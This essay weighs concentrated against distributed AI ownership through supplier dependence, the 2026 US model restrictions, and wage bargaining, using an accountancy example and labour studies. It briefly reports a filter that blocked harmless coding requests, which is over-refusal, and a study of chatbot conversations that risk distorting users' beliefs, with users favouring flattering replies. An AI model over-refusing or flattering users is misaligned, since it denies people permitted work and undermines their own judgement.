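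New developers often depend on money from established companies, though. OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026 included investments from Amazon and Nvidia. Goldstein and Salib reply that capital always comes from earlier successes and that these investors don't own or control the start-ups outright. But a company that supplies a developer with both money and chips can have a lot of influence over it without owning it.

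Their most important argument is that other developers can cheaply match the world's best model six months later. One reason they give is an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, but that is too slow to support the claim. At that rate, a $1 billion model would still cost about $590 million six months later, and even if costs halved every four months, it would cost about $350 million. They also cite DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, compared with over $100 million for the weaker GPT-4. But V3 came about 21 months after GPT-4, and the $5 million figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible.

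Their other reason is that large increases in compute bring only modest gains in ability, so a follower with much less compute can come close to the leader. How close it needs to be depends on the job.

Followers can save more through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, but this requires a leader to let outsiders use its best model. If the leading developers kept their best models to themselves, followers couldn't distill them, and the gap between them and the leaders could widen just as the most valuable systems appeared.

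Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1% as profit. Customers would pay prices close to those of the distributed world, but four companies would still decide what the leading systems did. The scenario covers only the companies that make models. Goldstein and Salib accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing are substantially more concentrated. A powerful supplier in those markets could take the profits that the model companies had lost to competition.

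### Mainframes and personal computers

Computers also once seemed suited only to large organisations. The AI safety researcher Boaz Barak recalls in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that in the 1960s they were large machines from companies such as IBM, and that many on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hackers wanted small, cheap computers that would free people from big institutions, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

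Barak, who wrote the essay after a discussion with Altman, thinks AI is moving the opposite way. The known route to more intelligence is more compute, data and power, so the systems are getting bigger and more expensive. Barak worries that concentration could be the default, but argues that scaling "does not determine the social or economic outcome", because people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for autonomy.

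The history of computers supports this only in part. Ordinary people came to own a different, smaller and cheaper machine rather than the mainframe, so the same technology did not pass to new owners. Still, this history shows that a technology's initial cost is a poor guide to who will be able to own it later. AI of any given ability is already becoming easier to own in a similar way. A firm can own a model that runs on a single graphics chip, although such models are well behind the leading ones.

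Whether that is good enough depends on what the owner wants it for. Someone writing letters on an Apple II didn't need a mainframe. An accounting firm may be content with last year's AI if it prepares tax returns correctly, but not if rivals use this year's AI to win its clients.

### What a crash could do

Even if the market has room for many developers, a financial crash could eliminate most of them. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed notes in Fortune (2026) that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have paid for much of their AI investment out of profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have needed to raise money from outside. If investors lost confidence, the start-ups would probably run out of money first.

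A crash might also hurt some of the larger companies that Wheeler expects to do the buying. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection that Big Tech will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half that amount in cash.

Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that American railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873 until seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the track. The track lasted for decades, so farmers kept benefiting from it after the investors had lost their money. Kshirsagar expects an AI crash to leave much less behind, because AI chips are useful for only one to three years and newcomers couldn't build a competitive business on old ones. That may be too pessimistic, since chips too old to train the next leading model can still run an existing open-weight one, and the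 buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips.

Politics as well as finance would determine who gets those assets. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn stranded data centres into a public cloud. The same crash could therefore leave the same machines with a few companies or with the public. This supports the first premise more strongly than the personal computer does, because here the technology would stay the same.

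### How owners change the technology

Even if the two worlds began with identical AI, their owners would soon build different things. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) argues that concentration results from the industry's habit of improving AI by scaling it up, and that the leading firms can then shape the direction of research. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that cloud companies profit from a "bigger-is-better" approach because it makes developers depend on their machines. On this view, the scaling that Barak treats as a fact about intelligence is partly a business strategy. But scaling also works, so developers who owned no data centres would still have reason to pursue it. Ownership seems more likely to influence how hard the industry looks for alternatives than to have created scaling.

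Owners also decide how much to share. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Most labs published their research quite freely until ChatGPT appeared, then stopped as competition grew fiercer. More competitors don't always mean more openness, so developers in a distributed world might keep more secrets than one would expect.

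Ownership may also change how fast AI improves. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt to argue that innovation is fastest somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. A company without rivals has less reason to improve its product, while a company whose rivals immediately compete away its profits can't pay for research. Goldstein and Salib think that a few leading developers with many close followers may be near the best balance. If so, AI could improve more slowly if it had only one owner or if nobody earned anything from a new model.

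Slower progress in a distributed world could cancel the benefit of wider ownership. If AI adds $1.8m after running costs, the accountancy practice gains $0.5m in the concentrated world with a fee of $1.5m, and nearly $1.8m in the distributed one. The practice would be worse off in the distributed world only if slower progress meant that its AI there added less than $0.5m, or 28% of what the concentrated world's AI adds. But if a regulator in the concentrated world capped the fee at $0.3m, the practice would gain $1.7m there, and the distributed world's AI would have to be at least 94% as valuable to match it. We can't infer how far behind a distributed world would fall from the current lag between open and closed models, because today's open developers can learn from closed leaders.

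The first premise therefore holds best for AI that is some months behind the frontier. Once someone has released the weights of such a model, one company or thousands can run it, and its abilities are the same either way. At the frontier, the realistic alternative to a single owner is a handful of rival developers, and even that depends on the market growing about as fast as the cost of training. The comparison also works better over a year or two than over twenty. Over the longer period, some of the differences between people's lives in the two worlds would come from technology that existed in only one of them. Ownership might still have caused those differences, but the comparison would no longer be between worlds with the same technology.

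## Dependence on whoever supplies the AI

If AI of the same ability can have one owner or thousands, the number of owners should affect people first by changing how much they depend on their supplier. The accountancy practice's supplier can raise the fee, change what the model will do or close the account. How much that matters depends on what the practice could do in response.

One party depends on another when it needs something, has no ready substitute for it, and the other party can choose to withhold it. All three conditions are necessary. A practice that uses AI only to write its annual newsletter has no real need for it, and one that could switch to an equally good service the same day has a substitute. If the law required the supplier to serve every paying customer at a regulated price, as it requires of many electricity companies, the supplier would have little freedom to withhold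 service, even if it were the only one available to the practice.

Dependence differs from reliance and from domination.

- Reliance is using something that one could readily replace. The practice relies on its stationery shop.
- Domination is being subject to power that nothing effectively checks, even if the holder never uses it.

A patient may depend on the only surgeon who can perform an operation, but courts and licensing boards limit what the surgeon can demand. A government that can jail its critics without trial dominates them even if they need nothing from it.

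### Emerson on power, Pettit on the kindly master

The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the standard account of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A controls, and less if B can easily get it elsewhere. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

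power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same holds in the other direction, because A usually wants something from B too. The AI supplier wants the practice's fee, but if it has 100,000 customers of that size, the practice has very little power over it. Emerson described four ways to even out such a relationship. The weaker party can want the thing less, which the accountants could do by keeping up their ability to work without AI. It can find another source, such as an open-weight model held in reserve, and this is the only one of the four examples that requires anyone besides the supplier to own AI. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, perhaps by becoming a customer the supplier likes to show off. Or it can join with others in the same position so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to, as the accountants could by negotiating through an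 association of practices.

Emerson's account doesn't explain what could be wrong with a powerful supplier that treats everyone well. The philosopher Philip Pettit addresses this in *Republicanism* (1997) with the case of a slave whose kindly master lets him do whatever he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes, the slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree all along, because he can act only with his master's permission. On this republican account, freedom is the absence of domination, so the slave needs enforceable limits on his master's power rather than a kinder master.

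Suppose the single supplier charges the practice only $0.2m out of goodwill. The practice's accounts would look the same as in the distributed world, but a new chief executive at the supplier could raise the fee to $1.5m. On Pettit's view, that power makes the two worlds different even if no one uses it.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If the master is almost certain never to interfere, they argue, the slave loses very little freedom. Critics add that if the mere possibility of interference counted, nobody could be free, since a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on someone. Pettit replies that a slave could then become freer by flattering the master to make interference less likely, which he finds a strange way to gain freedom. The dispute matters most when the powerful party's good behaviour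 is very reliable. It matters less for AI customers, because a supplier's good intentions don't guarantee that the service will continue.

### What the AI bill depends on

The earlier example left the single supplier's fee anywhere between $0.2m and $2.0m. Now suppose that the two sides split the gain from their agreement evenly. If Y is the practice's output with AI, d its output without AI and c the cost of running the AI, then

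fee = c + (Y − c − d)/2.

If Y is $6.0m, d is $4.0m and c is $0.2m, the gain is $1.8m. The fee is c plus half the gain, or $1.1m. If the staff lose skills and could produce only $3.0m without AI, the gain rises to $2.8m and the fee to $1.6m.

| | Output without AI: $4.0m | Output without AI: $3.0m |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill, one supplier | $1.1m | $1.6m |
| AI bill, many suppliers | $0.2m | $0.2m |
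| Practice keeps, one supplier | $4.9m | $4.4m |
| Practice keeps, many suppliers | $5.8m | $5.8m |

In the right-hand column, the practice pays $0.5m more because it has become worse at working without AI, not because the AI is better. With many suppliers, this loss of skill doesn't affect what the practice pays, because it can switch to another supplier if it falls out with one and never has to work without AI.

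The loss could leave the practice worse off than before it adopted AI. With one supplier and an even split, the practice keeps ($5.8m + d)/2. If d fell below $2.2m, the practice would keep less than the $4.0m it earned before it had AI.

The practice may get less than an even split. Each side would lose $0.9m if they failed to agree, which is 18% of what the practice keeps but trivial to a supplier with 100,000 customers. Suppliers also tend to publish prices that customers can only accept or refuse. A single supplier that knew what its customers could produce without AI might charge nearly $2.0m, and nearly $3.0m once they had lost their skills. With a published price, the fee would change if the whole profession lost its skills, but not if only one practice did.

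Economists call a related problem hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth much more inside a relationship than outside it, and the other party then demands better terms. Suppose the practice could spend $0.3m adapting its records to the supplier's model. The work would add $0.5m to that year's output, a net gain of $0.2m, but would be useless with any other model. Once the practice has spent the money, the supplier can renegotiate the fee and take half of the extra $0.5m. The practice would get back only $0.25m for its $0.3m, so if it expects this it won't invest, and both sides will miss out on the potential gain.

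A contract that fixed the fee in advance would help, but it would be harder to write one that also specified how good the model must be, which requests it may refuse and when the supplier may retire it. Ownership of the café mattered in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model because of the same gap in contracts. If many suppliers ran copies of the same open-weight model, the practice could take its adapted records to any of them and would keep the whole $0.5m.

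However, having many suppliers protects the practice only if moving is cheap. If moving costs $0.4m, the present supplier could charge up to $0.6m for a year's service before the practice would save money by leaving, unless a rival offered to pay for the move.

### Anthropic's models go offline

In 2026, AI customers learned that a supplier may have to withdraw a model even if it doesn't want to. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained that developers could choose to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other "trusted partners" got it. Another law firm, WilmerHale, emphasised in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the scheme was voluntary and that developers didn't need the government's approval to release a model.

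A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive to suspend access to both, on national security grounds, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

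The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the directive, but the service was not quite the same. A new filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. On several subscription plans, users could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits to use it.

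Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, written on the day of the directive, said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but disagreed. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe AI, provided the government used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is close to Pettit's complaint, because Anthropic accepted the power but objected to the lack of checks on it. Its customers could have made much the same complaint about their own position, because they lost the model in a dispute between a company and a government, neither of which had to consult them.

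The directive also meant that customers might in future have to check the nationality of people using their AI tools. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to do this. If the accountancy practice employed two Canadians, it might have to stop them from using software that their colleagues used all day.

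### OpenAI asks first

OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to everyone. On 26 June, it instead released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this, and said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that there were roughly 20 approved customers and that OpenAI had named none of them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest AI, with no law, process or oversight.

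The administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank saw this as formalising government approval for new frontier models, five weeks after an order that had not required such approval.

It is hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's decision was. The company described the limited preview as the best path to a wide release within weeks. But two weeks earlier, the same government had forced its main rival to withdraw a model, and OpenAI could see, even without a threat, that this could happen again. Pettit's slave is in a similar position when he guesses what his master would like.

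### The trusted partners

The government then went from asking for a delay to choosing who could have early access. Anthropic had picked the partners for its programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had picked those for its own, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report of 17 July that both lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026) cited CNBC's source as saying that the programme would create a central body with authority over which partners got new models.

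By early August, officials had finished the framework that the June order called for, and the leading AI companies had accepted it. The government didn't publish it, and Fortune (2026) reported that the secret parts included which models it covered and who the trusted partners were. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to a model during the 30-day government review, which officials from several parts of the administration would carry out with no single office in charge. A company that wanted to appeal might not know whom to ask. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership in the whitelist as possibly one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

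Friendly governments couldn't count on access either. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure AI supply chains, even as the White House restricted their access to frontier models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that decisions about who may use these models were quietly moving out of open politics.

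A supplier that gives its newest model only to chosen partners creates a kind of dependence that a general ban does not. If 20 accountancy practices have the model, the others may come to need it to keep up, whereas under a ban no practice would lose clients for lack of it.

### Anthropic's pause in November

The last restriction of the year was a supplier's own decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that catch misuse, but he gave no date for the pause to end. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted this passage but confused the release pause with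 a separate six-week delay in training the next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, made clear that the training delay didn't affect the availability of current models.

Amodei also argued that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on what its developers decide. Customers' access to AI also depends largely on those decisions. The pause is a good example of the kindly master because it looks well meant and cost Anthropic sales, yet customers have no say in whether the filters are good enough. But Anthropic took away nothing that customers already had, and a company has no general duty to sell everything it can make. The complaint would be much stronger if Anthropic were the only supplier.

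### Who went without, and for how long

| Restriction | Who went without | For how long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 offline | All customers | 19 days | Older Claude models, rivals' models |
| Mythos 5 offline | All approved partners | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for the rest | The same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol limited | Everyone except about 20 customers | At least 12 days | GPT-5.5, rivals' models |
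| New Claude models paused | The general public | No end date as of 30 November | Current Claude models, rivals' models |

The two companies' statements don't show how many customers switched models or what work they put off, but customers had alternatives in both cases. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout June. The company found that several of them, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the security work that had alarmed the government.

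The cost depends heavily on the fallback. If the accountancy practice had gone 19 days with no AI, it would have lost about $104,000 of output, or $156,000 if its staff had already lost skills. If it had switched to an older model that let it produce $5.6m a year, it would have lost only about $21,000.

The episode is weak evidence that losing a supplier does great harm, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have rebuilt their work around it. Losing a model after three years would be far more serious, particularly if its replacements disappeared at the same time. The episode is much stronger evidence about discretion, since hundreds of millions of people had a product on Friday afternoon and lost it that night, with no way to contest the decision.

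It also shows that having more suppliers isn't always enough. If ten American companies had been selling equally good closed models, one order to all ten would have cut off every foreign customer. No order to an American developer could have switched off a copy of Kimi K2.7 on a firm's own machines. Customers are better protected against a government if they hold the weights themselves, or have suppliers in several countries, than if they have many suppliers under the same law.

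### What the distributed world still depends on

A firm that runs its own model still needs chips, electricity, updates and someone who understands the system. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, whether AI is concentrated or distributed. A practice of 40 accountants that ran its own AI might end up depending on the one contractor who knew how the installation worked, instead of on a large company.

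These dependencies differ in how soon a cutoff causes harm. When a supplier closes an account, the service stops that day. If a chip maker refuses to sell to the practice, the practice can keep running its existing machines, perhaps for years, while it looks for another seller. Losing updates falls between the two. A model that covers only the 2026 tax rules becomes risky to use when the rules change, so the practice has until then to find someone who can update it.

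Free software offers a small example. In March 2016, a programmer withdrew an eleven-line piece of code called left-pad from npm, a public store of reusable code. Thousands of programs needed it, often without their developers knowing, and attempts to build new versions of them failed. But anyone could lawfully copy the code, so it was back within hours. Until then, the developers had depended on a stranger.

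Central supply also makes security flaws easier to fix, because one company can repair a flaw for all its customers overnight. If thousands of firms run their own copies, each has to install the repair, and some won't. A small firm without technical staff may be safer buying from one of several competing suppliers than running its own model.

### Losing skill and judgement

The example assumed that the accountants' output without AI would fall from $4.0m to $3.0m. Much of that loss could happen no matter who owns the AI. Someone who stops preparing tax returns by hand gets out of practice wherever the software runs. A firm can also lose the skill if experienced staff retire and their replacements have never worked without AI.

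Loss of judgement is harder to measure than loss of technical skill. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that should reflect the user's own values. One AI model filtered out conversations where these risks were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the risks in the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating.

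The most common severe danger, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two were rarer. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The rate of moderate or severe danger reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but was below 1% in those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

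Those figures measure potential harm. Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These two percentages are probably underestimates, because people who regret something later may never return to tell the chatbot.

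The study covers one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. It examined conversations rather than following people over time, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months of use. It also didn't compare different kinds of owner, but some of its findings are still relevant to ownership. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If people like being flattered and told what to do, competition won't fix the problem and could make it worse, since the most flattering supplier may win the most customers.

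In the most severe cases of reliance, users consulted Claude before almost every action and became distressed about message limits, which the supplier sets. A person with a private copy of the model would not face those limits, but might consult it just as compulsively.

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person is better off as long as GPS keeps working. But losing a skill makes people dependent when someone else can withhold the tool that replaced it. The American government runs GPS, and European governments built their own system, Galileo, partly to avoid depending on it.

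The accountants could guard against this by working without AI for one week a year, which would cost the practice about $38,000 in lost output. If this kept their output without AI at $4.0m instead of $3.0m, it would save the practice $0.5m a year in a negotiation with a single supplier. With many suppliers, it would not lower the bill, so the practice would have less reason to do it. Its staff might then lose more of their skills than under a monopoly, and they would be less prepared for a failure that affected every supplier at once.

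## Workers' bargaining power

Cheap AI leaves the accountancy practice with more money, which belongs first to the partners who own the practice. How much of it reaches the accountants they employ depends on those accountants' bargaining power.

Economists often model a wage negotiation with a formula that comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining:

wage = outside option + worker's share × (value of the work − what the employer could earn without the worker − outside option)

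A worker won't accept less than she could get elsewhere, and an employer won't pay so much that it would do better without her. The gap between those two limits is what the two sides together gain by agreeing. AI can change both limits and the gap.

- The value of the work is what the employer earns from the worker's output after paying the AI bill. AI raises it by making her more productive, but lowers it if rivals with the same AI cut their prices.
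- The outside option may be another job, working for herself or living on benefits. AI raises it if it helps her work alone and lowers it if other employers stop hiring.
- What the employer could earn without her is the income from the post if someone or something else filled it. AI raises this amount by doing more of her job unaided. It also does so by putting other accountants out of work, because they could then replace her.
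- The worker's share is the fraction of the gain that she obtains, from 0 to 1. It depends on how long each side can hold out, on the law and on whether workers negotiate together.

In this section, "bargaining power" covers more than the worker's share, because AI is likely to affect the other three terms more. Some economists use the phrase for the share alone.

### One accountant's wage

With an even split between the practice and a single AI supplier, the practice keeps $4.9m a year after the AI bill, or $122,500 for each of its 40 accountants. With many suppliers it keeps $5.8m, or $145,000 each. Suppose an accountant could earn $60,000 elsewhere, her share is 0.4 and, for now, the practice would earn nothing from her post if she left.

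| | Value of the work | Employer's earnings without her | Her outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $76,000 |
| One AI supplier | $122,500 | $0 | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| Many suppliers | $145,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $94,000 |
| Many suppliers, and AI can do much of her job | $145,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 | $64,000 |
| Many suppliers, and she can work alone with her own AI | $145,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $118,000 |

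Going from one AI supplier to many saves the practice $22,500 per head. The accountant gets $9,000 of that and the partners get $13,500.

Her wage changes much more if AI lets the practice earn $75,000 from her post without her. She and the practice together then gain only $10,000 from her staying, and her wage falls from $94,000 to $64,000. She does the same work with the same software, but earns $12,000 less than she did before AI. She is worse off than before AI once the practice could earn more than $45,000 without her, even if it couldn't replace her completely.

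If instead she could earn $100,000 alone with her own AI, the practice would have to pay her $118,000 to stay. She wouldn't have to leave to benefit, as long as the partners believed she could leave. But to work alone she would need clients, a licence and insurance besides AI. A contract that barred her from taking clients with her could remove the option, however cheap AI became.

Both changes could happen at once. The practice could then earn $75,000 without her, and she could earn $100,000 without the practice. That total of $175,000 is $30,000 more than the $145,000 they produce together. No wage would suit both sides, so she would set up on her own.

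It therefore matters who has AI. If 100,000 accounting practices in a country each ran their own AI, AI would be distributed, but accountants' wages could still be low if none of the practices' employees could use AI to earn a living alone. Access without ownership can sometimes be enough to help employees. An accountant who rents AI from one of several competing suppliers has nearly as good an outside option as one who owns a copy. If she had to rent from a single supplier, most of what she could earn alone might go on its fee.

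Wide access may also lower the price of accountancy. If competition between practices cut fees by a third, each accountant's work would bring in $100,000 instead of $150,000. After paying $5,000 for AI, the practice would keep $95,000, and the accountant's wage would be $74,000, a little below what she earned before AI. Her clients would benefit instead. The price cut would probably also reduce what she could earn working alone, since she would be selling to the same clients.

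Freelancers offer some evidence that this can happen. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites work by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to text- or image-generating AI got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and the leading image generators came out. A strong record didn't protect them. Freelancers seem well placed to profit from AI because they choose their own tools and have no employer to share the gains with, but their clients had the same tools and could do some of the work themselves.

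### When cheaper AI doesn't help the worker

Once AI can do much of a job alone, competition between AI suppliers may not help the person who holds that job. Suppose AI working without the accountant would bring in $80,000 from her post before the AI bill. With many suppliers, the bill is $5,000 per head, which leaves the $75,000 shown in the table. With one supplier, the bill is $27,500, so the practice would keep $122,500 before her wage if she stayed and $52,500 if she left. The practice pays for the AI either way, so the bill doesn't change how much she adds. She adds $70,000 whether there is one supplier or many, so her wage is $64,000 in both cases. The partners keep the whole $22,500 that competition saves.

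Replaceable workers may even do better under a monopoly. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy with three groups of workers: those AI can replace, such as translators and data processors; those who help build AI and can't be replaced by it, such as software architects; and those who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it, such as nurses. The wages of replaceable workers depend on the price of AI, because an employer can always buy AI instead. As AI improves and gets cheaper, their wages fall even though total output grows. Nurses' wages rise in line with output, and software architects' wages rise faster.

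A monopolist in this model charges more for AI and produces less of it, so employers replace fewer workers, and replaceable workers' wages fall less than they would under competition. But the economy also produces less. Jackson and Kanik show that a government could use taxes to leave every group better off than before AI. A tax on the monopolist's profit couldn't fund this in the early stages of adoption, however, because the profit grows more slowly than replaceable workers' losses during that period.

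The two examples differ because the accountancy practice pays for AI whether or not it fills the post, while the employer in Jackson and Kanik's model buys AI instead of hiring a worker. In the model, a high price for AI therefore protects the worker. Many real jobs lie between these cases. The model also assumes that everyone finds work at the going wage and that replaceable workers don't use AI to start their own businesses. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that more AI suppliers always mean higher wages, but it is of little use for predicting what happens when workers themselves hold the AI.

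### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on AI and jobs so far concerns hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in the sample each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

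Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

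The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more of them losing their jobs. Base pay hardly changed, which can still fit the wage formula. The formula predicts lower pay when employers can do without a worker, but it also predicts that some jobs will disappear. Suppose a trainee's work is worth $120,000 and she has the same $60,000 outside option as the accountant. If the practice could earn $75,000 without her, it could pay her at most $45,000. That is less than her outside option, so she wouldn't be hired, and her lost bargaining power wouldn't appear in the pay statistics.

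The detailed data fit this explanation fairly well. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and showed no such pattern where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained through practice, which would make experienced staff harder to replace.

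But they don't claim that AI caused the gap, with good reason. The shortfall among young workers in the most exposed group, compared with the least exposed, is about 18 percentage points, but it falls to about 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. And the equivalent gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in a national survey, which could be due to chance.

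Working from home is a rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are often ones people can do from home, where beginners may be harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Interest rates may also have contributed. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, but not for the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed firms.

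French data show a similar fall in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combined official records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Permanent contracts in this age group also ended less often, by 23% and 6% respectively. Firms that reported using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from others in how many people they employed. The findings matter for the accountancy example because accounting clerks are near the top of the French exposure ranking, alongside administrative and secretarial staff, according to Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés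 à l’IA*.

The fall in contract endings may partly reflect workers' fear of leaving their jobs, so it is not necessarily good news for them. When employers hire less, a worker who resigns can expect a longer job search, which lets her current employer pay her less. Consistent with this, the Bank of Canada found that the estimated risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people find it harder to get those jobs. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, however.

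Other Canadian evidence suggests that AI isn't what has reduced hiring. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. They couldn't tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* adds that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots appeared, again regardless of exposure, and that almost 90% of firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study reached that conclusion.

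None of these studies compares different forms of AI ownership. They compare more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, or firms that use AI heavily with firms that don't, in economies where everyone gets AI from much the same suppliers. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the data couldn't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller if AI were distributed. It would be more useful to compare accountants whose employers provide the AI with accountants in similar jobs who bring their own.

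### What unions have secured

Workers can also bargain over how their employer uses AI. For the accountant, that could be worth far more than a larger share of the gain. If a union raised her share from 0.4 to 0.5, her wage would rise by $8,500 when the practice couldn't do without her, but by only $1,000 when it could earn $75,000 without her. An agreement that stopped the practice from replacing her with AI would raise her wage by $30,000.

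Two American agreements take this approach. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with the film and television studios. Under the agreement, AI doesn't count as a writer and its text doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't use an AI-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. It can't require writers to use AI, but they may use it if the studio consents. The two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not.

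The other agreement covers video game performers. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and members approved a new contract in July 2025. Companies that want to make a digital replica of a performer's voice or likeness must disclose this and get the performer's consent. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so companies can't use their replicas to generate new material. The contract also raised pay by about 15% immediately, followed by three annual rises of 3%.

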